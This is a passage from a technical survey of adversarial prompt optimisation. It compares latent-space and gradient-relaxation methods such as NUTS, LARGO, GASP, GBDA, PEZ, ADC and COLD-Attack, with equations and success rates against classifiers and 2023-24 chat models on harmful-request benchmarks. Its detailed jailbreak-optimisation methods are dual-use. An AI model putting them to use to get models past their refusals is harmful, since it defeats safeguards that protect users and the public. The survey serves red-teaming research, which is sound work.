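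Once the gradient can pass through the choice of words, the chain rule does the rest. If $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ of the trigger, then

$$\nabla_n L = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial n}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

Greedy search uses the gradients $\nabla_{e_i} L$ to rank replacements at each position separately. NUTS backpropagates these gradients through the decoder and generator to the noise and sums the results. A step based on this sum can change all the words together.

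Without a limit, the noise could drift far from anything the generator saw in training, and the text would fall apart. NUTS therefore uses projected gradient descent. The search starts at random noise $n_0$ and updates it by

$$n_{k+1} = \Pi\left[\,n_k - \eta\,\nabla_n L\,\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the vector to a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $n_0$. A vector $n$ inside the ball stays as it is. A vector outside moves back along a straight line to the surface, at $n_0 + \epsilon\,(n-n_0)/\lVert n-n_0\rVert$. Song and colleagues used a radius of 10 and 1,000 steps.

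The outcome depends on the starting noise, so they ran the search from 256 starts and chose among the resulting triggers with the score

$$m_1 + 0.05\,m_2.$$

Here $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under the trigger, as a fraction, and $m_2$ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better for both. In an invented example, candidate A reduces accuracy to 0.10 with a GPT-2 loss of 9.0, so it scores $0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55$. Candidate B reduces accuracy only to 0.20 but has a GPT-2 loss of 6.5, so it scores $0.20 + 0.325 = 0.525$. NUTS picks B, the weaker but more fluent trigger. With this weight, one unit of GPT-2 loss adds as much to the score as five percentage points of accuracy.

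Using many starts matters a good deal. For eight-word triggers against negative film reviews, the 256 candidates left the classifier with an average accuracy of 23% (standard deviation 10 points), while the chosen trigger left it with about 10% on the same data. Dropping the GPT-2 fluency term from the selection would have reduced test accuracy on film reviews by less than one further point, and GPT-2 assigned the triggers selected that way a much lower probability.

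### How strong the triggers were

Song and colleagues compared NUTS with Wallace and colleagues' greedy search on two datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) of film reviews and the sentence pairs of SNLI. Both searches chose from the same words, and on SST both had to avoid words that carry sentiment. The table gives the classifiers' test accuracy under eight-word triggers, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The random phrases column shows the best of 256 phrases that the generator wrote from random noise, without using gradients.

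| Correct label | No trigger | Random phrases | NUTS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST positive | 89.00% | 43.23% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| SST negative | 82.57% | 39.69% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| SNLI entailment | 89.76% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SNLI neutral | 86.52% | 8.01% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.83% | 42.79% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

Greedy search is the stronger attack on these classifiers. It beats NUTS in four of the five comparisons and ties it in the other, and the largest gap is more than 11 points, on positive reviews. The case for NUTS is that its triggers come fairly close in effectiveness and read better. In a human study, most raters found them more natural than the greedy ones.

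The random phrases help separate the generator's contribution from the search's. On entailment, almost any phrase works as a trigger, so that row can't be used to judge either search. On negative reviews, using the gradient lowered accuracy from 39.69% to 8.55%, which is strong evidence that a search through latent space can find effective triggers even though the gradient is approximate.

Shorter triggers widened some of the gaps. Three-word triggers from NUTS reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 43.01%, while those from greedy search reduced it to 18.92%. On negative reviews, the best three-word NUTS trigger, "combined energy efficiency", reduced accuracy to 19.96%, while the greedy trigger "vividly riveting soar" reduced it to 9.10%. The greedy trigger presumably contains no word from the excluded list, but it still sounds like praise. "Combined energy efficiency" has nothing to do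 with films, so the error it causes is easier to attribute to the classifier.

Greedy search sometimes found weaker triggers when it could use more words. Its five-word trigger for contradictions reduced accuracy to 13.44%, but its eight-word trigger reduced it only to 23.02%. On positive reviews, it also did worse with eight words than with five. Three extra words should normally give an attacker more options, so the longer searches probably stopped at poor solutions, as one would expect when words interact. Song and colleagues also gave greedy search 256 random starts and the same final selection, but the strength and naturalness of its triggers did not change.

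On SNLI, the fluent three-word trigger "there is no" reduced accuracy on neutral pairs to 2.52%, but some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. The trigger goes in front of the hypothesis, where it reads like a negation, so it may have changed the correct label. Wallace and colleagues also found that "no" is among the words closely tied to contradictions in this dataset. The more sense a trigger makes, the more likely it is to alter the meaning of the input.

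### Gaps and jumps in latent space

A latent search can only return text that its generator can produce. Zhao, Dua and Singh trained theirs on SNLI sentences of up to ten words, many of them descriptions of everyday scenes, and its variations on "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include men playing an accordion and playing with an elephant. A search using this generator would be unlikely to find a trigger made of legal or medical terms. Even on text like its training data, the autoencoder misses a lot, since its reverse perplexity was three times that of real text.

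NUTS may do worse partly because its generator doesn't produce some effective phrases. Song and colleagues also tested the best of 256 random word sequences, which need not be grammatical. On negative reviews, these reduced the classifier's accuracy to 20.07%, half the accuracy left by the best of 256 random phrases from the generator. On contradictions, the generator's phrases did better, reducing accuracy to 42.79%, compared with 50.82% for the random word sequences. Restricting the search to natural text can therefore help or hurt, depending on what fools the classifier.

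The argument for latent search also assumes that nearby vectors decode to similar phrases. Otherwise the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the effect of a step. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) found that, in adversarial autoencoders, even minimal changes to the latent vector can change the text unpredictably. Its remedy was to train the model to reconstruct sentences from corrupted versions, so that similar sentences would get similar vectors.

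Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, measured such jumps in variational autoencoders, a related family in which the encoder produces a small cloud of vectors for each sentence instead of a single point. For two neighbouring vectors $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ that decode to sentences $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, they compute

$$\frac{\text{distance}(x_i, x_{i+1})}{\text{distance}(z_i, z_{i+1})}.$$

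A very high ratio marks a "hole", where a tiny step changes the text disproportionately. In one case, the hole decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman" and the vector next to it to "a married couple is resting". A tiny part of one model's latent space contained more than 200 holes along 85 straight paths.

That count needs some caution, because the rule flags ratios that are extreme compared with the others, and most sets of measurements contain some outliers. The text itself is better evidence that holes reduce fluency only slightly. For the basic model trained on SNLI, the average perplexity was 1,569 for text from holes, 1,529 for text from neighbouring vectors and 41,247 for text from an untrained decoder. The greater danger for a trigger search is that the phrase changes completely and the gradient that led there no longer applies. NUTS may need its 256 starts partly for this reason,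 although no one has measured holes in its autoencoder.

A search can also leave the region covered by the decoder's training data. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) proposes that the latent spaces of text autoencoders have large holes, areas with few or no training sentences, and that moving a latent vector can put it in one, where the decoder may fail. Li, Peng and Lin dispute that these holes are empty, because text decoded from them is much better than text from an untrained decoder. But both papers give a reason to keep a search close to the training data, which is the purpose of the ball in NUTS.

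Song and colleagues tried radii from 2 to 50 for the ball. Too small a radius left too few phrases to choose from and weakened the attack, while too large a radius produced unnatural text. Their choice of 10 allows large changes to the noise if the NUTS generator, like the text model of Zhao, Kim and colleagues, takes 100 random numbers as noise. A vector of 100 such numbers has a typical length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the ball would reach from the starting point all the way to zero. A full-length step at right angles to the starting vector would give a length of about 14, which random noise almost never has. The ball therefore limits how unusual the noise can become, but it doesn't keep the noise typical.

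### Language models as generators

The autoencoders above are small, and language models now write far better text. Two later methods apply latent search to chat models, using language models to produce the words. The attacked models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the methods' success rates are of historical interest.

In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) start with a continuous vector in place of added text. They adjust it by gradient descent until the chat model becomes likely to comply with a request it would normally refuse. No one can type a vector, so they have the same model put it into words. If the text doesn't work, they convert it back into a vector and repeat the process from there. Putting the vector into words may not preserve its effect, and successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average.

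LARGO succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 42% of 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and GCG succeeded on 39%. Under a stricter test, in which another language model grades how specific and convincing each answer is, the figures were 28% and 25.5%. With 200 requests, gaps this small could easily be chance. LARGO led by much more on two other models, with 51% to 20% on Llama 2 13B and 79% to 54.5% on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The paper's headline lead of 44 points comes from Llama 2 13B alone and is over a different method, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

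LARGO's text was also far more fluent than GCG's, with an average perplexity of 65 against 3,250 on Llama 2 7B. When Li, Wang and Mao looked for a single trigger that would work on many requests, LARGO succeeded on 20% to 22% of new requests across the three models, and GCG on 5.5% to 9.5%. The comparison may favour LARGO because they gave both methods the same number of iterations, and one iteration of LARGO contains a whole run of gradient descent while one iteration of GCG changes a single token.

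The generated words seem to carry over something that the gradient put into the vector, rather than confusing the model merely by being fluent and irrelevant. When Li, Wang and Mao had the model put random vectors into words, the text was readable but succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with 42% for optimised vectors. The optimised attack gets several rounds, but even ten independent attempts at 2% each would succeed only about 18% of the time.

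Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, use no gradients from the target. They train a language model to write candidate phrases for each request, and represent each phrase by a vector taken from that model's internal activations. They then use Bayesian optimisation to choose which phrase to test next. This method fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores of the phrases tested so far, which gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty for each remaining phrase. It favours phrases for which either is high. If one phrase has a predicted score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3, a rule that adds the two numbers would test the second phrase, because it might turn out much better than expected.

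To turn a vector $z$ back into text, GASP picks the existing phrase with the nearest vector:

$$e(z) = \arg\min_{e_i}\ \lVert z - z_i \rVert.$$

GASP tests only phrases from a finite pool, so if the pool is fluent, every phrase it tests is fluent, and no small step can lead to nonsense. But the search can't find phrases outside the pool. In NUTS, a gradient step can lead to a phrase that no one has listed, whereas GASP uses its latent space mainly to put the pool in a sensible order. New phrases appear only when Basani and Zhang retrain the generator to prefer the phrases that scored well.

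With one attempt per request, judged by the same strict test used for LARGO, GASP succeeded on 56% of requests against Mistral 7B, compared with 22% for GCG and 64% for AutoDAN. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 9%, compared with 54% for AutoDAN. With ten attempts per request, its success rates rose to 84% and 34% on those two models. AdvPrompter, which also trains a language model to write triggers, was the only competitor given ten attempts, and it reached 71% and 8%. AdvPrompter took 1.75 times as long to train as GASP. A language model rated GASP's prompts 0.94 out of 1 for readability.

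Basani and Zhang also report higher success rates by their own evaluator, including 71% on Llama 3 8B with ten attempts, compared with 34% on the outside test. The outside test is the safer guide because their evaluator also guides the search, which may have learned to satisfy that evaluator's particular criteria. They found that the generator did much worse without the latent search and the retraining that follows it. Because that comparison removes both, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing phrases in latent space and how much from teaching the generator to write better ones.

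## The case for adjusting all tokens at once by gradient descent

Gradient descent on the tokens could reach any sequence, because it works with mixtures of the whole vocabulary, whereas a latent search can only return phrases that its generator produces.

Gradient descent also makes fuller use of each gradient. With eight positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one backward pass gives 400,000 slopes, one for each token at each position. A greedy search uses them to shortlist replacements, runs the model on perhaps a hundred candidates, and then changes one token. Gradient descent uses all 400,000 to adjust every position, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

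A gradient is most accurate close to the point where it was computed, which favours small steps. In the earlier example with a loss of $(e-1)^2$, the linear estimate was badly wrong for a jump from $e=0$ to $e=3$. For a small step to $e=0.1$, the estimated change in loss is −0.2 and the actual change is −0.19.

Finally, the loss can include any other differentiable term, such as one for fluency or similarity in meaning. With a fluency term, a greedy search can get stuck at "a dog barks" and never reach "two dogs bark", because changing only one of the three words makes the sentence ungrammatical. Gradient descent can move a little weight towards "two", "dogs" and "bark" in the same step.

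The disadvantage is that the search ends with a mixture, and no one can type a mixture.

### Gumbel-softmax

Guo and colleagues call their method the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). If the matrix $\Theta$ is its table of $n$ positions by $V$ tokens, the softmax function turns row $i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{ij})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp(\Theta_{iv})}.$$

The aim is to find the matrix that gives texts with the lowest average loss when each token $z_i$ is drawn from its row. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a randomly drawn token has no derivative with respect to the probabilities used to draw it.

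Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offer a way round this. They start from an older trick for drawing a token. Take a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each token, compute the Gumbel noise $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, add it to the log of the token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the right probability, and all the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on $\Theta$. Picking the highest total is still an abrupt choice, so Jang and colleagues replace it with another softmax:

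$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a single token. Suppose two words have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise happens to be 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31 and −0.02, so an ordinary draw would pick the second word. At $T=0.1$, the softmax gives that word a weight of 0.95. At $T=1$ the weight is 0.57, and at $T=10$ it is 0.51, close to an even mixture.

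Low temperatures therefore give the model something close to real text, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. At high temperatures the gradients are steadier, but the input no longer resembles text. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. They also describe a "straight-through" version, which uses the single chosen token in the forward pass and the smooth version only to compute the gradient. On a model that generates images of handwritten digits, the smooth version reached a test loss of 101.5 and the straight-through version 107.8, so using discrete choices during training made the result worse.

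GBDA uses the smooth version, so the weighted average embedding that the model receives at position $i$ is

$$e(\tilde{\pi}_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V}\tilde{\pi}_{ij}\,e_j.$$

### What GBDA optimises

GBDA rewrites a given text $x$ so that a classifier gives it the wrong label while the meaning stays close to the original. Its objective adds three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\left[\,\ell(e(\tilde{\pi})) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde{\pi})\,\right].$$

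The first term, $\ell$, is the adversarial loss. If $\phi_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$, then

$$\ell = \max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\ 0\right).$$

If $\kappa=2$, the correct label scores 4 and the best wrong label scores 1, the loss is 5. The loss reaches zero once a wrong label leads by 2. The adversarial term then contributes nothing to the gradient, so the updates improve only fluency and similarity until the lead drops below 2.

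The fluency term is the negative log-likelihood under a language model $p$, extended from tokens to mixtures:

$$\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\tilde{\pi}_{ij}\,\log p(j \mid \tilde{\pi}_1,\dots,\tilde{\pi}_{i-1}).$$

For real text, where each row has a single 1, this is the quantity underlying perplexity.

The similarity term, $\rho$, is one minus BERTScore, a measure of how alike two texts are. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It matches each token of the original to the token of the new text with the most similar vector, then averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight.

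### Results on text classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier and a GPT-2-based classifier before and after the attack.

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 2.5% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
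| Yelp (reviews) | 97.3% | 4.7% | 97.8% | 2.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.0% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 7.6% |

BERT-Attack, a leading method that replaces words without using gradients, reduced the AG News classifier's accuracy to 10.6%. Guo and colleagues take the difference from GBDA's result as a sign that gradients find better attacks, though GBDA also had access to the model's weights and BERT-Attack did not. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack.

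The figures measure how often at least one text drawn from the final distribution fools the classifier, because Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts for each input and stopped at the first success. If only 4% of draws succeeded, 100 independent draws would contain a success about 98% of the time. Drawing texts takes little compute, so this is a fair way to run the attack, but the figures don't show how much of the low loss carries over to the sampled texts.

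The model may also have answered correctly in some of the attacks counted as successes. One sentence pair begins with a statement that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values. The second sentence, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", contradicts it. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model's prediction switched from contradiction to entailment. But the new sentence roughly follows from the first, so the attack may have changed the correct label instead of causing an error. Changing one small word barely affects a similarity score averaged over a sentence, even when the change reverses the meaning.

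Converting the tokens to text and back changed about 2% of them. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after this conversion, so the results in the table already reflect these changes.

### Rewriting one text, one position at a time

GBDA replaces some of the tokens in one text rather than searching for a universal trigger, and it cannot insert or delete tokens. The matrix also seems much larger than necessary. A 100-token review and a vocabulary of 50,000 require five million numbers, although most successful attacks change only a few words.

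The same mathematics would work for a universal trigger. The matrix would cover only the trigger's positions, the loss would be an average over many inputs, and the similarity term would disappear because there would be no original text for the trigger to resemble.

Drawing the final tokens independently is a more lasting limitation. If the search ends with each position split evenly between the words of "a dog barks" and "two dogs bark", eight sentences are equally likely and only two are grammatical. The fluency term discourages such distributions, but the matrix cannot represent that "two" belongs with "dogs", so the search can avoid the problem only by concentrating the probability on one sentence.

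### The relaxation gap

The search doesn't always settle, and the mixture it finds may have a much lower loss than any real text. Take an invented model in which the embedding is a single number, word $a$ is at −1, word $b$ is at +1 and the loss is $e^2$. With probability $p$ on $b$, the mixed embedding is $2p-1$ and the loss is

$$(2p-1)^2.$$

Gradient descent reaches $p=0.5$, an equal mix of the two words, where the embedding and the loss are both 0. Either real word has a loss of 1, so the relaxation gap is 1 and the optimisation hasn't helped choose between them.

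This gap appears because the search computes the loss of an averaged embedding instead of the average loss of real texts. The average loss over real draws from this distribution is 1 at every value of $p$, so a search that could compute it would not have rated any mixture better than a real text. This also holds for longer triggers. If the other positions stay fixed, the average loss is a weighted average over the tokens at one position, so putting all the weight on the best token can't raise it. Repeating this for each position gives a real text at least as good as the mixture.

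Gumbel-softmax reduces the gap when the temperature is low. Each sample is then close to −1 or +1, so the loss computed during the search is close to 1. However, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that Gumbel-softmax doesn't push the underlying probabilities towards a single token. If two words each have a probability of 0.5, each sample can be nearly a real word, but the samples keep switching between the two.

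Restricting a prompt to real tokens can make it less effective. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that help GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, classify film reviews. A prompt made of freely chosen vectors reached 93.35% accuracy, while the best prompts made of real tokens reached about 88%. The paper also cites earlier work showing that replacing each vector of a finished prompt with the nearest token makes it much worse.

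The gap is also a problem for attacks on chat models. Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), found that the loss rose sharply when they converted their optimised mixtures to single tokens. Those mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens, so the nearest single token was far away.

### PEZ

Wen and colleagues avoid measuring mixtures at all. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector $P$ for each position but always runs the model on the nearest real tokens, $\text{Proj}(P)$. It then applies the gradient from those tokens to the continuous vectors:

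$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla L(\text{Proj}(P)),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. In the invented example, PEZ would only ever see the loss of 1 at either word, so the false solution at 0 would not attract it.

PEZ keeps its continuous vectors between steps, so small updates add up. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1, the slope at 0 is −1 and each step moves the vector by 0.1. A simple projected search moves from 0 to 0.1, rounds back to the token at 0 and repeats this forever. This is probably what slowed Wallace and colleagues' projected gradient descent (PGD). PEZ moves to 0.1, then 0.2 and so on, and after six steps the nearest token is the one at 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea of keeping the continuous vectors from research on networks with binary weights, where it had replaced methods that round after every step.

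On film reviews, PEZ did only slightly better than a search that rounds after every step, with 88.1% accuracy compared to 87.6%. The template with no added prompt reached 80.8%. Wen and colleagues argue that PEZ is also less sensitive to the step size, because its memory of earlier updates averages out noise in the gradients.

PEZ has worked well for finding words that describe an image. Its eight-token prompts led an image generator to produce pictures almost as similar to the originals as those from a captioning tool that used about 77 tokens (similarity scores of 0.697 and 0.707 on one of four image collections). One prompt, for a picture of a camp under the stars, included "milkyway" and "campfire" among less readable tokens. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a version for this task that keeps the best prompt from any step, which is sensible because later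 prompts can be worse. PEZ is still used as a baseline, for example in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

PEZ takes its gradients only at real text, so it loses one advantage of a mixture. In the earlier two-position example, the gradients at $(a,a)$ pointed away from $(b,b)$, and only gradients at a mixture pointed towards it.

### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues measure mixtures of tokens, but force them to stay close to single tokens. Their version of PGD drops the softmax and adjusts the probabilities directly. A gradient step can leave numbers that are negative or don't add up to 1, so the method replaces each row with the nearest valid set of probabilities. The valid sets form a simplex, a generalised triangle with one corner for each token.

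To find the nearest point, the method subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose a step leaves three words with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.15 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.10, and setting the last to 0 makes the weights add up to 1. This projection gives words with small weights a probability of exactly zero, while a softmax always leaves them some probability.

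A second projection limits how evenly the weight is spread. It uses a form of entropy called the Gini index,

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/k$ for an even mixture of $k$ tokens. If $c$ is that even mixture, then

$$\lVert p-c\rVert^2 = \sum_j p_j^2 - \frac{1}{k} = 1 - S(p) - \frac{1}{k}.$$

Limiting the Gini index to $S$ therefore means staying at least a distance $R=\sqrt{1-S-1/k}$ from the even mixture. The method moves any closer point straight outwards to that distance. For example, the probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 have an index of 0.455 and are 0.21 from the even mixture. With a limit of 0.32, $R$ is 0.42, so the method doubles the distance, giving 0.8 and 0.2. If the move makes any probability negative, the method repeats the first projection. That can raise the index again, but over repeated steps the index comes within the limit.

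The method also lets the trigger's length vary, which GBDA cannot do. Each position $i$ has a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ determines how much one token influences the other, and the method adds $\log m_i + \log m_j$ to it. At $m_i=1$ the token has its normal influence. As $m_i$ falls to 0, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the token loses its influence. Gradient steps can therefore insert or remove a token gradually.

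After every step, the method takes the most probable token at each position, measures the loss of that real text, and saves the best text so far. This shows how large the relaxation gap is at each step, but doesn't remove it.

Geisler and colleagues tested the two additions on Vicuna 7B, a chat model from 2023. The loss below is the cross-entropy of the wanted response, averaged over requests, with its standard error.

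| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simplex projection only | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| With variable length | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| With variable length and entropy limit | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

The average improves with each addition, but the differences are smaller than the standard errors, so the table is weak evidence that either addition helps. A loss of 0.092 already corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wanted response, which left little room for improvement. The table also has no row for the entropy limit without variable length. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to their choice of relaxation, which adjusts probabilities directly instead of using Gumbel-softmax.

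On one request to another 2023 model, the projections reduced the possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about 10. Even so, the search sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better real text.

### Tightening the constraint as the loss falls

Hu and colleagues explain why a softmax might hold a search back. If $z_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $w_k$ is the number that the softmax converts into it, the chain rule gives

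$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = z_k\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} - \sum_j z_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\right).$$

The slope is proportional to $z_k$. Other things being equal, a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a slope 500 times smaller than one with a probability of 0.5, so once a token becomes unlikely, its probability is hard to raise again. Gumbel noise reduces this problem by occasionally giving an unlikely token a large weight. When a search adjusts the probabilities directly, a token's probability can rise from zero in a single step.

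Their own method, Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained optimisation (ADC), adjusts the probabilities directly and changes the strength of the constraint as it goes. At each step it counts how many tokens of the wanted response the model would predict wrongly, given the current mixture, and allows each position to keep

$$S = \exp(\text{number of wrong predictions})$$

tokens. With ten wrong predictions, the limit is about 22,000 tokens, which is hardly a limit at all. With three it is 20, and with none it is 1, so every position becomes a real token. ADC keeps the tokens with the most weight, sets the rest to zero and rescales. When $S$ isn't a whole number, it varies the limit between positions. One wrong prediction gives 2.7, so in an eight-position trigger six positions would keep three tokens and two would keep two.

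The schedule lets the search move freely while the loss is high, then gradually converts the mixture into actual tokens once the loss has fallen. Hu and colleagues used two chat models from 2023 to compare this schedule with fixed limits, and a separate classifier judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
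| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that the handling of the gap matters. Using only real tokens throughout gave a weak search on both models, as expected if mixtures provide better gradients. Allowing three tokens per position throughout worked on Vicuna but never on Llama 2, probably because the mixtures stopped working once each position had to become a single token. A fixed limit that works on one model can therefore fail completely on another.

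ADC also depends heavily on momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one. Without it, the success rate fell to 4.0% on Llama 2 and 11.9% on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues think the gradient at a single sparse point isn't very informative, so the search needs to combine gradients from many points, much as PEZ does with its continuous vectors. The optimiser may therefore have caused some of the early failures of relaxation.

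ADC slows down once the loss is low, so Hu and colleagues' stronger version uses gradient descent to find a promising region, then switches to GCG's greedy search for the last steps.

### Regularised relaxation

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise the embeddings directly, without any probabilities. Such vectors can drift far from every real token. To prevent this, they add a penalty for distance from $\bar{e}$, the average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary:

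$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar{e}\rVert^2.$$

At the end, the method replaces each vector with the nearest token. The penalty pulls vectors towards the region where Chacko and colleagues believe most tokens lie, but not towards any specific token. They base this belief on a plot where the average embedding has values close to zero. This is weak evidence, because widely scattered embeddings can also average near zero. In the invented example with words at −1 and +1, the average is exactly the mixture's false solution, so the penalty would make it harder for a vector to leave the gap between the words.

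The method's results support it better. Chacko and colleagues ran it with and without the penalty on 200 harmful requests, and counted a success only when two other models both judged the reply harmful. With their more lenient threshold, the penalty raised the success rate from 19.5% to 58.5% on Vicuna and from 33% to 40.5% on Llama 2. Since 33% of the attacks on Llama 2 succeeded without the penalty, some freely optimised vectors do keep their effect after rounding.

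### Sampling with noise and decoding with a language model

All these remedies choose the final token at each position separately. In *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) instead have a language model write the final text. They designed the method for harmless tasks such as writing a sentence that contains certain words or filling in the middle of a story.

The method gives each text $y$ an energy, a weighted sum of terms that are low when the text meets a requirement:

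$$E(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(y), \qquad p(y) = \frac{\exp(-E(y))}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text with an energy one unit lower is about 2.7 times as likely. The goal is to sample from this distribution, which yields a variety of good texts instead of a single best one.

To do so, the method keeps a list of scores $\tilde{y}$ for every token at every position and updates them all by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

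$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise starts large, so the search can escape poor solutions, and shrinks over time. With suitable noise and step sizes, the continuous scores approach samples from the distribution that the energy defines, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the text made from them.

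The fluency term differs from GBDA's in a way that affects the gap. If a language model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", GBDA's term is lowest when all the weight is on "dog". Qin and colleagues' term compares the two distributions in the other direction,

$$-\sum_v p(v)\,\log \text{softmax}(\tilde{y})_v,$$

and is lowest when the mixture is also 0.6 and 0.4. GBDA's fluency term therefore helps to push a mixture towards one token, while this one keeps it spread out and leaves the choice to the decoder.

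The decoder works from left to right. At each position, the language model lists the most likely next words given the text so far, and the method picks the listed word with the highest score in $\tilde{y}$. After "two", the list is likely to contain "dogs" and not "dog", so the words agree even if their scores were close. This corrects the main weakness of drawing each word independently. But the list may leave out the words that gradient descent scored highest, so this step can also create a gap between the optimized scores and the final text.

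A comparison on a harmless task supports using continuous updates. Qin and colleagues compared their continuous method with Mix-and-Match, which samples discrete text directly, on rewriting story endings to fit changed beginnings with as few edits as possible. Mix-and-Match mostly stayed close to the original endings, and its rewrites fitted the new beginnings less well. Qin and colleagues attribute this to discrete sampling getting stuck near its starting point. Their method also took about a third less time with a language model of similar size.

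Adding requirements can still make the text less fluent. When Qin and colleagues generated sentences from lists of required words, their method included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for a specialised search, but its sentences were less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 rather than 29. When the method wrote the missing middle sentence of a story, removing one of the energy terms raised the human rating for grammar from 4.17 to 4.61 out of 5 but slightly lowered the rating for overall coherence.

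One of their terms rewards a passage for making the text that follows it more likely, so that a word inserted before "has eight legs" would fit. An attack on a chat model needs the same mathematics, with the model's reply as the text that follows. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, therefore add GCG's loss to the energy as one more term:

$$E(y) = \lambda_1 E_{\text{attack}}(y) + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}}(y) + \dots$$

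Other terms in the energy can preserve the meaning of an original request or favour words with a certain tone. The search converts the scores to text only once, at the end. Guo, Yu and colleagues say that the resulting text is typically not fluent without the guided decoder, so a fluency term in the energy isn't enough on its own.

They tested the method on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging whether each reply did what the request asked. It succeeded on 66% to 90% of requests across four chat models from 2023, about level with GCG on three of them and well ahead on the fourth. In the same test, GBDA succeeded on 8% to 18% and PEZ on 6% to 22%. On two of the models, both did worse than the requests without a trigger, which succeeded 30% and 26% of the time. Guo, Yu and colleagues changed the noise, the energy and the decoder together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.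 It does show that gradient descent over all tokens can succeed on chat models, despite the poor results of GBDA and PEZ.

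## The case for sampling whole prompts from a learned model

Gradient descent has to start again for every new request, unless it looks for one trigger meant to work for all of them. A model that has learned which prompts go with which responses could avoid this repetition. To find a prompt for a given response, a researcher would sample prompts from the model and test them. The learning takes the most computation, but it happens once, during training, and every later request reuses the result. Researchers call this amortised optimisation.

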